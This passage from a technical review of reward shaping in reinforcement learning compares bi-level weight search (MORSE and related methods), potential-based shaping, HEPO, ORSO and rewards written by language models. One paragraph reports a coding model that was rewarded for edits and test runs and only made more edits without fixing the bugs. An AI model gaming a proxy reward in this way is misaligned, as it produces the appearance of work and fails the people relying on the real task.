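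Both studies also lack a comparison that would show how much the heuristics contributed. Gupta and colleagues do not list a comparison with a learner trained on the task reward alone, although deleting a suspect heuristic is the obvious alternative to correcting it. One reviewer of Hu and colleagues wanted to replace the heuristic with a constant 1 and start the weights at zero, so that the outer loop would have to learn a reward from scratch. If this version performed as well as the original, the designer's knowledge would have added nothing. Hu and colleagues supplied an extra experiment, but the reviewer thought they had misunderstood the request.

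Another reviewer of Hu and colleagues' paper still opposed it because nothing guarantees that the best policy under the learned reward is also best for the task. Hu and colleagues replied that learning a good policy from the heuristic seems more important than such a guarantee when a neural network can only approximate the best policy. This defence is reasonable if the outer loop works, since it can set a harmful heuristic's weight to zero, but it didn't always do so in the test with random rewards.

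The outer loop also needs a task score that responds to the weights. CartPole has one, because even a poor policy can hold the pole up a little longer than before. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of lessons from training a coding model with 14 billion parameters, describes a case without one. The model never fixed the bugs it was given, so the trainers added points for editing files, running tests and producing a list of changes. These heuristics gave the model something to learn from, but it only made more edits and ran more tests, without fixing anything. The project had no outer loop, and adding one would probably not have helped, because every choice of weights would have scored zero on the task.

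Finally, these experiments assume that the outer score is the true reward. *A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning*, a newer theoretical paper, makes the same assumption. In its account of reward shaping, the designer cannot change the original reward, and the combined reward is judged by how well the resulting policy does on the original. A heuristic counts as harmful only if it lowers the outer score, so none of these results cover the case where the score itself is faulty.

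### Two estimates that stall on harder tasks

One reviewer complained that Hu and colleagues gave little reason to prefer any of their three estimates to the others. In December 2025, Xie and colleagues compared their style of estimate, which follows the inner updates, with Gupta and colleagues' implicit estimate, which uses only the end of training. They ran both on the hard versions of HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d, without jumps to new weights. The two performed about equally well, and Xie and colleagues think this is because both got stuck in local optima. Their printed formula for the implicit estimate contains errors, so it is not entirely clear what they compared.

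The heuristics in this comparison were good and came from expert code, but their weights started at random values between −1 and 1. About half the weights therefore had the wrong sign, and the outer loop had to move them across zero, as it had in CartPole. It often failed to do so here. In CartPole, it had only one heuristic to correct, and the score rose with each extra step of balancing. These robots had two or three weights that had to suit one another, and every attempt that fell short scored zero.

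## Escaping poor local optima in the space of weights

Gradient steps stall wherever a small change in the weights leaves the success rate at zero. For example, the robot that can stand still, walk or sprint will sprint and fail when its torque weight is 0.1 and its other weights are 1. Raising the torque weight to 0.2 doesn't change this, so the success rate provides no gradient towards the larger weight that would make the robot walk.

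A random jump solves this problem. If a program draws the speed and torque weights uniformly between 0 and 1, walking is the best policy for about 71 per cent of the draws. The chance that walking is not the best policy for any of five draws is about 1 in 450.

Xie and colleagues show the effect on a harder version of CartPole, in which the learner must balance the pole while moving the cart to the right. The combined reward has four terms. The learner gets 100 points for surviving all 100 steps, 1 point for each step it survives, and 1 point for each step the cart spends beyond position 0.5. The last term is a harmful heuristic that deducts 1 point whenever the learner pushes the way a conventional balancing controller would.

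They trained REINFORCE ten times under each rule for changing the weights. When the outer loop followed the gradient from random starting weights, about 30 per cent of attempts succeeded. When it also reset the weights to new random values after every five gradient updates, about 50 per cent succeeded, which matched the best weights from a grid search. Ten runs per rule is a small sample. If each run either nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails, these rates mean five good runs against three, and a lead at least that large would appear about a third of the time if resets had no effect.

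### How rugged the landscape is

Xie and colleagues argue that gradient methods get stuck because the map from weights to success has many peaks. There is some reason to expect fewer peaks if the weights are constant and the learner always finds the best policy. The combined return is linear in the weights, so if walking is the best behaviour under two sets of weights, it is also best under any average of the two. The weights that make walking best therefore form one connected region. Separate peaks can still appear if different behaviours succeed under different weights and the weights in between favour behaviours that fail, if the learner can't find the best policy for some weights, or if some training runs are lucky.

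As evidence, they plotted performance against the reward weights for Walker2d, a two-legged robot, and found a surface with many peaks. They drew about 100 random sets of three weights, trained a policy on each, and recorded how well it did. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the points vary most, to reduce the three weights to two axes, and interpolated the surface between the points.

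Some of those peaks may not be real. *AutoRL Hyperparameter Landscapes* (2023) trained agents repeatedly with identical settings. By the last phase of training, returns clustered around more than one value for 61 per cent of the settings of SAC, a common learner, and 80 per cent of those of PPO, the learner used for Walker2d. A single training run can therefore land in a good or a bad cluster by luck, and interpolation turns each lucky run into a peak. Compressing the weights to two axes also leaves out about a third of the variation, because random weights spread about equally in every direction, so neighbours in the picture may be far apart.

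Dierkes, Hoos and colleagues (2024), in *Combining Automated Optimisation of Hyperparameters and Reward Shape*, mapped performance more reliably by averaging ten PPO runs at every point. For each map, they varied one reward weight in Lunar Lander and one setting of the learner, such as the discount factor, over a 100 by 100 grid. Some boundaries between weights that worked and weights that failed were sharp. The good region for the weight on distance was not convex, so a straight line between two good points could pass through bad ones. The maps confirm that performance can drop sharply, but each varies only one reward weight, so they can't show how many local optima appear when several weights change together.

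*ARLBench* (2024), a benchmark for tuning learners' settings, notes that tuning problems often have a single peak, but it found several peaks in some reinforcement-learning problems, even after averaging ten runs. In *Agent-Driven Autonomous Reinforcement Learning Research* (2026), an AI agent tuned the reward weights of a four-legged robot in successive batches. Increasing the stability penalties improved the robot's tracking up to a weight of 10, but a weight of 12 was destructive. The lowest velocity error fell from 0.38 to 0.263 by the twelfth batch, and two more batches brought no improvement. The paper calls this a local optimum, but two batches without improvement do not show that a better setting exists elsewhere.

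A designer can sometimes make the landscape less steep. In the task where Kusaka and colleagues saw exploding gradients, lowering the penalty for one zone from 30 to 20 or 10 reduced the problem. If the designer doesn't need such a large penalty, lowering it takes little effort and can be tried before a wider search.

There is good evidence for flat stretches and cliffs, but the number of separate peaks is uncertain. Flat stretches alone are enough to stall a gradient method, and a jump can help it escape either a flat stretch or a poor peak.

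### The algorithm

Xie and colleagues call their method MORSE, short for Multi-Objective Reward Shaping with Exploration. It alternates small gradient steps with occasional jumps to new weights:

1. Train the policy on the current combined reward. One round consists of collecting experience and updating the policy from it.
2. After a set number of rounds, adjust the weights by 3 to 10 gradient steps, stopping early if they settle.
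3. After a larger number of rounds, check whether the success rate has risen by less than a threshold since the previous round. If so, jump to new weights with probability $1-P$, where $P$ is the current success rate.
4. For a jump, draw 1,000 candidate sets of weights at random and score each for novelty.
5. Pick one candidate at random, favouring those with high scores.
6. Reset the policy and return to the first step.

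The search jumps only when progress has stalled, so weights that are still improving are kept. The probability of a jump then depends on the success rate, which makes the search less likely to discard weights that already work. A stalled search always jumps at a success rate of zero, but only one time in ten at 90 per cent. Even so, a policy that stays at 90 per cent and fails the progress test every time has only a 35 per cent chance of getting through ten checks without a jump. Anyone using the method should therefore save the best weights and the policy trained on them.

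The novelty score comes from random network distillation, a technique for rewarding agents that visit unfamiliar states. A target network with fixed random parameters turns each set of weights into an arbitrary number. A second network, the predictor, learns to reproduce those numbers for the weights that the search has already used. The score of a candidate $w$ is the predictor's squared error:

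$$V(w)=\big(f_{\text{pred}}(w)-f_{\text{target}}(w)\big)^2$$

The error should be small near weights that the predictor has trained on and larger elsewhere. The program then picks candidate $i$ with probability

$$p_i=\frac{e^{10V(w_i)}}{\sum_j e^{10V(w_j)}}$$

This rule, a softmax, can still choose any candidate. With errors of 0.5 and 0.1, the first candidate is 55 times as likely to be chosen as the second. With errors of 0.05 and 0.01, it is only 1.5 times as likely, and the choice is close to random. The strength of the bias towards new weights therefore depends on the size of the networks' outputs, which is unrelated to the robot.

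The score also does not account for only ratios mattering, so after trying weights of 1 and 0.5, the search may treat 0.2 and 0.1 as new. With two to nine weights, a designer could probably get much of the same benefit by dividing each set by its largest weight and measuring the distance to the nearest set already tried.

The policy needs resetting because a trained policy has usually stopped varying its actions. A robot that has learned to stand still under the old weights may never try the movements that the new weights reward. MORSE replaces the whole actor (the network that chooses actions) and the last layer of the critic (the network that predicts returns), so the robot must learn to move all over again. Xie and colleagues suggest that future versions could avoid this by keeping reusable knowledge about each reward.

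The intervals between jumps determine how many sets of weights the search can try. The last column below gives a rough count of these sets, based on the published intervals and training lengths, using the hard versions of the first three robots.

| Task | Heuristic rewards | Rounds between weight updates | Rounds between possible jumps | Possible jumps per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 2 | 5 | 25 | 48 |
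| Hopper | 3 | 5 | 25 | 48 |
| Walker2d | 3 | 15 | 50 | 24 |
| Quadcopter | 3 | 20 | 100 | 10 |
| Robot dog, short list | 2 | 20 | 250 | 8 |
| Robot dog, full list | 9 | 20 | 250 | 20 |
| Arm reaching for a target | 4 | 20 | 250 | 12 |
| Arm lifting a cube | 5 | 50 | 500 | 10 |

Taken literally, the printed pseudo-code checks whether to jump only in rounds that also update the weights by gradient. For Walker2d, multiples of 15 and 50 coincide only every 150 rounds, which would leave about 8 possible jumps instead of 24. The pseudo-code also resets the policy at every check, even when the weights stay the same, which would throw away a successful policy. The text describes the reset as part of changing the weights, which makes more sense.

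### Tests on artificial surfaces

Training robots is slow, so Xie and colleagues first tested the search without training any. They replaced the inner loop with a formula that gives each pair of weights a score between 0 and 1. They built three types of surface, ten of each: a flat surface with a few sharp spikes, a smooth polynomial with several peaks, and the output of a random neural network. Each search ran ten times per surface, with 100 steps to find the highest point.

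In the table, a fixed schedule makes a jump after every ten gradient updates, and a conditional schedule also depends on the score. Two of the strategies, CEM and CMA, draw five candidates at a time and use the best two to choose where to sample next.

| When to jump | How to choose new weights | Spiky | Polynomial | Network | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | – | 0.200 | 0.832 | 0.945 | 0.659 |
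| Fixed schedule | Novelty | 0.102 | 0.690 | 0.695 | 0.496 |
| Conditional | Random | 0.701 | 0.872 | 0.946 | 0.840 |
| Conditional | CEM | 0.302 | 0.711 | 0.770 | 0.594 |
| Conditional | CMA | 0.801 | 0.698 | 0.932 | 0.810 |
| Conditional (MORSE) | Novelty | 0.873 | 0.799 | 0.946 | 0.873 |

Nearly all of MORSE's advantage over plain gradient steps comes from the spiky surfaces, where the slope is almost zero at most starting points. On the polynomials, plain gradient steps did slightly better than MORSE, and on the random networks the two did equally well.

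Conditional jumps to random weights raise the average from 0.659 to 0.840, about 85 per cent of the total improvement. The novelty score adds the remaining 0.033, while the standard deviation of both averages is around 0.3. On the polynomials, random choice performed better than novelty.

The spread of results on the spiky surfaces suggests that each search either found a spike or missed it. The published standard deviations are consistent with plain gradients finding a spike in two of ten searches, random jumps in seven and MORSE in about nine. The gap between plain gradients and MORSE is very unlikely to be luck, but if random jumps and MORSE were equally good, a gap at least as large as the one between them would still arise almost 30 per cent of the time.

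The poor score of the fixed schedule looks odd at first, because it tries many starting points. The likely explanation is that the score measures where each search ended, and a fixed schedule abandons good points as readily as bad ones. If one start finds a spike 20 per cent of the time, ten independent starts find one with probability

$$1-0.8^{10}\approx 0.89$$

That is close to MORSE's result. The calculation favours restarts because it doesn't account for each start getting only a tenth of the gradient steps, but it suggests that simply restarting and keeping the best point found would be a strong alternative to MORSE.

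### Results on simulated robots

The main experiments cover the eight tasks in the table above, with eight training runs for each method. Xie and colleagues compared MORSE with constant hand-tuned weights and with a gradient-only outer loop, which they say is equivalent to Gupta and colleagues' method. MORSE beat the gradient-only method in every task and came close to the hand-tuned weights, to which Xie and colleagues call its performance "comparable". They took the thresholds for success from policies trained with the hand-tuned weights.

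The gradient-only method performed much worse on the hard versions, which have a wider range of weights, while MORSE remained stable. This is consistent with the idea that a poor start is the main problem, because the wider range contains many more bad starting points. MORSE also completes the whole search within one training budget, and each run took less than an hour and a half on a single graphics card.

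However, a gradient-only run has one random starting point, while a MORSE run on HalfCheetah can have almost fifty. A fairer comparison would restart the gradient-only method several times within the same total budget and keep the best result. The search for the robot dog was also easier than one would expect for nine terms, because it did not have to find the sign of any weight. If only one of the 512 combinations of signs worked and gradients could not change a sign, 20 random jumps would find it about 4 per cent of the time.

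More generally, if a fraction $p$ of starting weights leads to success, $k$ independent jumps find at least one good start with probability $1-(1-p)^k$:

| Share of good starting weights | 8 jumps | 20 jumps | 48 jumps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 57% | 88% | 99% |
| 1% | 8% | 18% | 38% |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 2% | 5% |

The novelty score may improve these odds by avoiding repeats, but it can't guarantee success within a limited budget. An unlimited number of jumps would eventually land in any good region, but the learner must also succeed there before the next jump is due. A high success rate also doesn't prove that the combined reward has the same best policy as the task. No method in Bahrpeyma's review that chooses additional rewards by measured performance comes with a proof that the task's best policy stays the same. Bahrpeyma treats this as a gap in these methods and does not claim that such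 a method is impossible.

### Which parts of the method matter

Xie and colleagues removed one part of MORSE at a time on the hard versions of HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d. Jumps without gradient steps performed worse than the full method, so the gradients seem to help once a jump has found a reasonable starting point. Jumping at fixed intervals hurt final performance because the search moved away from weights that already worked.

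Replacing novelty with random choice made little difference on Hopper, where many combinations of weights work. On Walker2d, novelty covered the space of weights faster than random choice did. This agrees with the results on artificial surfaces, where novelty helped most when good regions were rare.

Keeping the old policy after a jump also made the results worse, but the study did not test resetting the policy while keeping the same weights. PPO can succeed or fail by luck under identical settings, so some of the benefit of jumping may come from restarting with a fresh policy rather than from the new weights.

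Usaratniwart, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, acknowledge a similar gap. Their method trains thousands of policies and keeps good ones, so part of its gain may come from selecting lucky policies. They propose repeating the whole search with the reward held fixed. The same control would answer the question for MORSE, and the only code change needed would be to switch off the weight updates.

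The method is sensitive to the interval between jumps. Xie and colleagues tried intervals from 10 to 200 rounds. Ten rounds give the learner about 164,000 simulated steps, which may be too few to learn a task even with good weights, and the search would then discard those weights. Two hundred rounds give it 3.3 million steps but allow only about six jumps in the whole run. The best interval depends on how quickly the learner would succeed with good weights, which a designer doesn't know for a new task.

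By contrast, changing the outer learning rate from 0.00001 to 0.01 had little effect. Xie and colleagues attribute this to limits on the size of each gradient and on the range of weights. The jumps may also contribute more than the gradient steps to finding good weights, but results were worse without gradients, so the gradient steps still seem to matter.

### Other ways to search

A common alternative to random jumps is Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the scores so far and uses it to choose the next weights. Xie and colleagues found that it did worse than the novelty score on the three hard robots. This is plausible when a search can try only a few dozen sets of weights and many score zero, because those scores give the model little information. Bayesian optimisation could do better with a graded criterion or a larger budget.

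Random search is a stronger baseline than it sounds. Dierkes and colleagues compared it with DEHB, an evolutionary method that trains many candidates briefly and only the promising ones in full. Both versions used DEHB to tune the learner's settings, so they differed only in how they chose the reward weights. The table shows the median task score for three of their environments.

| Task and learner | Random weights | Weights from DEHB |
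|---|---|---|
| Ant, PPO | 8,013 | 8,049 |
| Humanoid, PPO | 5,112 | 5,433 |
| Humanoid, SAC | 5,913 | 6,033 |
| Wiping a table, SAC | 134 | 136 |

DEHB usually did better, but by at most about 6 per cent here. Each search used as much compute as 80 full training runs with SAC or 133 with PPO. DEHB's short runs carry the same risk as a short interval in MORSE, because a reward that helps late in training may look useless early on.

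*Dual-Evolving Reinforcement Learning for Automated Reward Design* (2025) found a similar gap when training a language model to solve maths problems. Random search with the same inner-loop compute ended 2.7 per cent below a method that learned to propose better rewards.

Evolutionary searches can use many more trials if the designer has enough compute. Usaratniwart and colleagues used CMA-ES, a fuller version of the CMA strategy, with 60 candidates in each of up to 100 generations. At 81,920 steps per candidate, a full search takes about 490 million steps, or almost 25 times MORSE's budget for a hard robot. Even then the search did not fully converge, because random differences in training disturbed the ranking of the candidates.

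Their method passes the best policy of each generation on to the next instead of resetting it, which is evidence against the idea that new weights always require a new policy. The difference from MORSE may be the starting point. They first train a policy for 30 million steps on a dense reward, so each candidate begins with a robot that can already move. MORSE jumps to new weights when a policy is failing, so less of that policy is worth keeping.

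No evolutionary method works best on every task. In *Evolutionary Discovery of Developmental Reward Schedules in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nadelsticher Ruvalcaba (2026) compared four of them on two grid worlds. Each method searched for 15 numbers that described how the weights on three heuristics changed during training. An agent trained on the task reward alone averaged 0.668 in the first world and 0.871 in the second. L-SHADE did best in the first world, with 0.744, but averaged only 0.266 in the second, where CMA-ES reached 0.902.

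The poor result shows how a search can settle on weights that scored well by chance. The searches trained one agent per candidate set of weights, always with the same random seed, the number that fixes the chance events in a run. In the second world, they stopped improving after the first batch of 12 candidates, so they had in effect picked the best of a few random draws. When Nadelsticher Ruvalcaba retrained agents on the weights L-SHADE had picked, using ten seeds, seven scored zero. Another method, differential evolution, got exactly the same average, probably because it had picked the same weights.

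Conditional restarts have also appeared in searches by AI agents. In *Beyond Scripted Search*, Li, Tan and Wang (2026) let a language model write whole reward functions, up to 128 per task, each needing its own training run. Under a fixed rule, the model must refine the best reward so far and start afresh only after several rounds without improvement. Removing either half of the rule made no difference in traffic control, where feedback arrives at every step, but in running a power grid, where feedback is sparse, refining without fresh starts lost most of the gain. This independently supports the principle behind MORSE, although here the model could rewrite the reward terms as well as their weights.

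### A procedure with warning signs

The first five steps below follow the practical advice of Xie and colleagues, with added signs that something has gone wrong. The last is a precaution against lucky runs.

1. Narrow the range of each weight as far as existing knowledge allows, and plan for more training if good weights are likely to be rare. If the budget allows only ten jumps and there are nine uncertain signs, the search is too wide.
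2. Let the policy settle before changing the weights or considering a jump. A success rate that is still rising when a jump is due means that the interval is too short. The published HalfCheetah settings are themselves doubtful here, because they update the weights after five rounds, or about 82,000 steps, when a freshly reset policy is unlikely to have settled.
3. Change the weights slowly, especially early in training. Weights that swing back and forth or rush to the end of their range suggest that the steps are too large.
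4. Check the series that approximates the inverse Hessian. If its terms grow instead of shrinking, skip the update.
5. Reset the policy after each jump, and check that its actions vary again. If the robot immediately repeats its old behaviour, the reset has probably not worked.
6. Save the best weights, then train new policies on them with several fresh seeds. If most of those policies fail, the search found a lucky run.

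If jumps across the whole range all score zero even with long training, more jumps are unlikely to help. The criterion may be too strict, or the heuristics may lack something the task needs. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, for example, new weights fixed only one of the two poor reward functions.

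## Other ways to use imperfect heuristic rewards

A search over weights can be long, and even a successful one doesn't prove that the learned reward has the same best policy as the task. Designers who want that proof, or are unable to run a long search, can instead rewrite the heuristics so that these don't affect the best policy, require the trained policy to reach a minimum task score, or choose among complete reward functions, including ones written by a language model.

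### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell introduced potential-based shaping in 1999. The designer writes a potential $\Phi(s)$, a guess at how promising each state is, and rewards the agent for changes in it:

$$R_\Phi=R_{\text{task}}(s_t,a_t)+\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)$$

Moving to a better state earns a reward, and moving back costs about as much. Over an attempt of $T$ steps, the potentials in between cancel:

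$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big)=\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

If the potential is zero wherever an attempt ends, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. The agent does not control where it starts, so shaping adds the same amount to every policy's return and the best policy stays the same.

In the grid with a bonus in the centre, suppose the potential is 50 at the centre and 0 elsewhere, with $\gamma=0.95$. Entering the centre gives a reward of $0.95\times50=47.5$. Leaving one step later gives $-50$, which is discounted to $-47.5$ and cancels the first reward. An agent that circles forever now earns 0 instead of 513, and one that goes on to the goal earns $0.95^4\times100\approx81$. A potential of 5 or 5,000 would give the same two totals, so the designer doesn't have to find a safe size for the bonus. But if a time limit can end the attempt at the centre, the agent keeps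 the reward for its last entry, and the guarantee fails.

Potential-based shaping also combines well with learned weights, because a weighted sum of potentials is a potential. If the designer turns every heuristic into a potential, an outer loop can choose any constant weights without changing the best policy. Bahrpeyma notes that the classical guarantee covers only potentials that stay fixed over time, so it would be safest to freeze the weights for the last part of training.

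Keeping the best policy the same doesn't mean that the agent finds it sooner. Gupta and colleagues cite a result by Wiewiora about Q-learning, which corrects its estimate $Q(s,a)$ in proportion to an error. Write $\tilde Q$ for the estimates of a learner that receives shaping, and let $Q=\tilde Q+\Phi$. Its error is

$$R_{\text{task}}+\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)+\gamma\max_{a'}\tilde Q(s',a')-\tilde Q(s,a)=R_{\text{task}}+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)$$

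The right-hand side is the error of a learner without shaping. The designer could therefore get the same updates by adding $\Phi(s)$ to the initial estimates. A good initial guess can save a lot of exploration, but it only changes where the learner starts.

For policy-gradient methods, Gupta and colleagues prove that shaping leaves the expected gradient unchanged. Shaping changes the return from step $t$ from $G_t$ to $G_t-\Phi(s_t)$, and the subtracted amount is the same for every action the agent could take in that state. It therefore changes only the noise in the gradient estimate, which falls if $\Phi$ is close to the return the agent can expect and rises if it is far off. A robot that has never succeeded gets no extra guidance, on average, from shaping with REINFORCE. Learners such as PPO usually replace part of the return with a learned estimate, and for them the potential can still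 act as a useful initial guess.

The results for shaping in Gupta and colleagues' experiments look much worse than we would expect from this theory. In CartPole, shaping scored 8.98 steps out of 500 with the heuristic that rewards copying a good controller, and 500 with the heuristic that punishes it. However, both heuristics depended on the agent's action, which the original theorem doesn't allow. The shaping term was $\gamma h(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})-h(s_t,a_t)$, where $h$ is the heuristic reward, so the same cancellation leaves $G_t-h(s_t,a_t)$, which depends on the action. With the first heuristic, the agent loses 5 points for copying the controller and gains 1 for doing something else, so it in effect trains on the heuristic with its sign reversed. This explains both scores, and it means that we can learn little from the CartPole test about shaping as Ng, Harada and Russell defined it.

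The MountainCar test with a reward for speed is fairer, because the car's speed is part of the state. Shaping scored 0.00 there, as the result about gradients predicts for a sparse task that the learner hardly ever completes by chance.

Potential-based shaping works well when the designer has a good measure of progress, such as distance to the goal, and the learner estimates values. It works poorly for action penalties, such as those on torque, because they can't be written as a potential over states.

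### A minimum task score

*Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint* starts from the complaint that a guarantee about the best policy is little help if the learner never finds that policy. Its method, HEPO, aims for a policy that does better on the task than one trained on the heuristics alone. It trains both policies at once. Write $J$ for the task return, $H$ for the heuristic return and $\pi_H$ for the policy trained only on $H$. The main policy $\pi$ solves

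$$\max_\pi\ J(\pi)+H(\pi)\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad J(\pi)\ge J(\pi_H)$$

The standard way to handle such a constraint is to add it to the objective with a multiplier $\alpha\ge0$:

$$L(\pi,\alpha)=J(\pi)+H(\pi)+\alpha\big(J(\pi)-J(\pi_H)\big)$$

Since $J(\pi_H)$ doesn't depend on $\pi$, the main policy simply maximises $(1+\alpha)J(\pi)+H(\pi)$, which is an ordinary combined reward with a weight of $1+\alpha$ on the task. The multiplier moves in the direction that lowers $L$. The slope of $L$ in $\alpha$ is $J(\pi)-J(\pi_H)$, so with a step size $\eta$ the update is

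$$\alpha\leftarrow\max\big(0,\ \alpha-\eta\,[J(\pi)-J(\pi_H)]\big)$$

If $\eta$ is 0.1 and the main policy succeeds 30 per cent of the time while the heuristic policy succeeds 70 per cent, each update raises $\alpha$ by 0.04, giving the task reward more weight. Once the main policy succeeds more often than the heuristic policy, $\alpha$ falls back towards zero.

HEPO therefore adjusts only one weight, while a bi-level method adjusts all of them. It can strengthen the task reward relative to the heuristics as a group, but it can't rebalance speed against torque or correct a heuristic that has the wrong sign. But HEPO never drops the heuristics completely. When the main policy is well ahead, it trains on the plain sum of the task and heuristic rewards, so a torque penalty still affects training even if the task criterion doesn't include torque.

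The constraint requires little when the heuristic policy does badly on the task. Take the robot that can stand still, walk or sprint, with a speed weight of 1 and a torque weight of 0.1. A policy trained on the heuristics alone sprints, which scores 0 on the task. Every behaviour meets a minimum of 0, so $\alpha$ stays at zero, and the main policy also sprints because sprinting has a combined return of 8.8, against 4.7 for walking. HEPO wouldn't fix this, though an outer loop that jumped to a larger torque weight would.

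The main benchmark covered 29 simulated tasks, 9 with various robots and 20 with pairs of robot hands. On average, a run with HEPO had a 62 per cent chance of beating a run trained only on the heuristics, where 50 per cent would mean no difference. The advantage is modest, but experts had written and tuned these heuristics, and no other method in the comparison beat them. The plain sum of task and heuristic rewards did slightly worse than the heuristics alone. Potential-based shaping did no better than the task reward alone, although the printed formula again uses a heuristic that can depend on actions.

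A small human study tested lower-quality rewards. Twelve graduate students with varying experience of robotics each had a short time to write a reward for a robot arm that opens a cabinet. Half tested their rewards with HEPO and half with PPO, so that the designs would not all suit one learner. The researchers then trained both learners on all twelve final rewards. They scaled the scores so that PPO trained on the experts' reward scored 1.

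HEPO scored 0.94 and PPO 0.44 on an average that excludes the best and worst quarters of the runs. HEPO did clearly better on 9 of the 12 rewards. Three of the rewards on which PPO did badly resembled the experts' version but had different weights. One weighted the action penalty at 1 instead of the experts' 7.5. HEPO came close to or beat the experts' score with all three. Two other students gave the distance term the wrong sign, which rewarded the arm for moving away from the cabinet.

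Part of HEPO's advantage may come from the task reward rather than the constraint, because HEPO received both the task reward and the students' heuristics, while PPO trained only on the heuristics. The study's results table has no row for PPO trained on the plain sum of the two rewards, which would have separated the two effects. The paper also does not compare HEPO with a bi-level method on any task, though it cites several such methods.

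HEPO needs no more simulated attempts than PPO, because each policy collects half of them and both learn from all of them. However, it needs memory for two policies, which the paper names as an obstacle to using it for large language models. There is also no proof that the main policy converges to the best one. Results also depend on which policy sets the minimum. Replacing the heuristic policy with one trained on the task reward alone sometimes gave worse results than using no task reward at all.

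### Choosing among complete rewards

A designer may have several complete reward functions and not know which is best. Training a policy on each one to the end wastes most of the computing time on bad candidates. Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *ORSO*, treat the choice as a bandit problem, in which a gambler must decide which of several slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", to play. Their method gives every candidate its own policy and then repeats three steps:

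1. Pick one candidate.
2. Train its policy for about a hundredth of a normal training run.
3. Score that policy on the task reward and update the estimates used for picking.

ORSO's candidates can be different weightings of the same heuristics, so it can serve as an outer loop without computing an outer gradient. Unlike MORSE, ORSO keeps the policy of a candidate it sets aside and can resume training that policy later.

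D³RB, the picking rule that worked best, tries to keep the candidates' regrets equal. A candidate's regret is the total amount by which its policies have fallen short of the best possible score so far. Suppose the best candidate's regret after $n$ rounds of its own training is $\sqrt n$, and a weak candidate falls short by 0.5 in every round. After 100 rounds, the best candidate has a regret of 10, which the weak one reaches in 20 rounds. After 400 rounds, the best candidate has a regret of 20, which the weak one reaches in 40 rounds. The weak candidate's share of the two candidates' training time therefore falls from 17 to 9 per cent.

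Zhang and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the regret of every candidate is at most

$$6d\sqrt{n+1}+5c\sqrt{(n+1)\ln\frac{K\ln T}{\delta}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of rounds spent on the best candidate, $d$ measures how slowly that candidate learns, $K$ is the number of candidates, $T$ is the total number of rounds, $c$ is a constant and $\delta$ is a small allowed chance of failure. Because $K$ appears only inside a logarithm, adding candidates hardly changes the limit for each one.

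The proof makes the strong assumption that one candidate has the highest total score at every stage of training. In the paper's motivating example, one reward looks better early on and another overtakes it later, so the proof doesn't cover that case. The method also assumes that at least one candidate is nearly as good as possible.

The experiments used six simulated tasks and rewards written by the language model GPT-4. With a budget of 15 normal training runs, ORSO reached a 56 per cent higher task reward than training every candidate to the end. With a budget of 10 or more, it also beat rewards designed by experts. ORSO on one graphics card reached the experts' level about as fast as training candidates in parallel on up to eight cards, though Zhang and colleagues estimated these times from the duration of a single training step.

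Simple selection rules also did well. Even trying all the candidate rewards for a while and then committing to the leader worked much better than training with each one to the end. The choice of rule mattered more on a four-legged robot with 48 or 96 candidates. D³RB still found a good reward, while rules that committed early did no better on average than the experts' reward. For ordinary use, Zhang and colleagues recommend 8 candidates and as large a budget as possible.

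### Rewards written by language models

If the list of heuristics lacks something the task needs, a language model might supply it, whereas new weights or a better way of choosing among the heuristics will not. Eureka, a system from 2023, made this approach popular. It gives a language model a description of the task and part of the simulator's code, and the model writes a batch of reward functions as programs. Eureka trains a policy on each, keeps the reward with the best task score, and asks the model to improve it. This is also an outer loop, but it searches over programs instead of weights.

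Keeping only the best reward from each batch can lead to the same dead ends as following a gradient. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RF-Agent*, keep every reward in a tree, with each new reward attached to the one it came from. To choose which reward to revise next, the program favours branches that have scored well but also gives credit to those it has seldom tried. The language model adds its own estimate of how likely each reward is to produce expert behaviour, which helps while all the task scores are still near zero. It then revises the chosen reward in one of five ways:

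- add or remove terms
- change only the weights
- borrow terms from the best rewards so far
- reason from the history of the branch
- write something deliberately different

Gao and colleagues tested this on 17 tasks. For seven of them, they report average scores on a scale where 0 is the result of training on the task score alone and 1 is the result of training on the experts' reward. Those two results differ by only 0.07 on the task where a robot arm opens a cabinet, and dividing by such a small number gives that task a huge influence on the average. The last column below leaves it out.

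| Language model | Method | Published average | Average without the cabinet task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Eureka | 0.63 | 0.83 |
| GPT-4o-mini | RF-Agent | 1.70 | 1.25 |
| GPT-4o | Eureka | 2.00 | 1.19 |
| GPT-4o | RF-Agent | 2.68 | 1.34 |

RF-Agent is still ahead and beats the experts on average, but its lead over Eureka shrinks from 0.42 to 0.15 with the more capable language model. Both language models date from 2024, so the choice of search method may matter less with current models than these results suggest.

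The main drawback is the amount of training required. Each method could try up to 80 rewards for each of these seven tasks and up to 512 for each of the other ten, and every reward needs its own training run. Gao and colleagues say that the tree search doesn't reduce this need.

*LLM-ALSO* (Wu, Zheng and Xiong, 2026) gives the language model much less freedom. Its agents must find and collect food together on a grid. The reward is a weighted sum of six potentials for behaviours such as exploring the map, approaching food and sharing out targets. One language model diagnoses problems in training, and another proposes new weights and an overall strength. The program tests each proposal by briefly training a copy of the current agents with it. It also trains a copy with the weights unchanged, and adopts a proposal only if the copy trained with it performs clearly better.

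This control is useful because agents usually improve with more training, whatever their weights. In one run that Wu and colleagues describe, the program adopted new weights at the first checkpoint but kept the existing ones at the second, where the best proposal was only about as good as no change.

On easy maps, every method eventually collected all the food. On the hardest map, with the MAPPO learner, LLM-ALSO's best score was 0.98, compared with 0.85 for the best fixed potentials and 0.75 for the task reward alone. With the QMIX learner, no method scored above 0.10 on that map.

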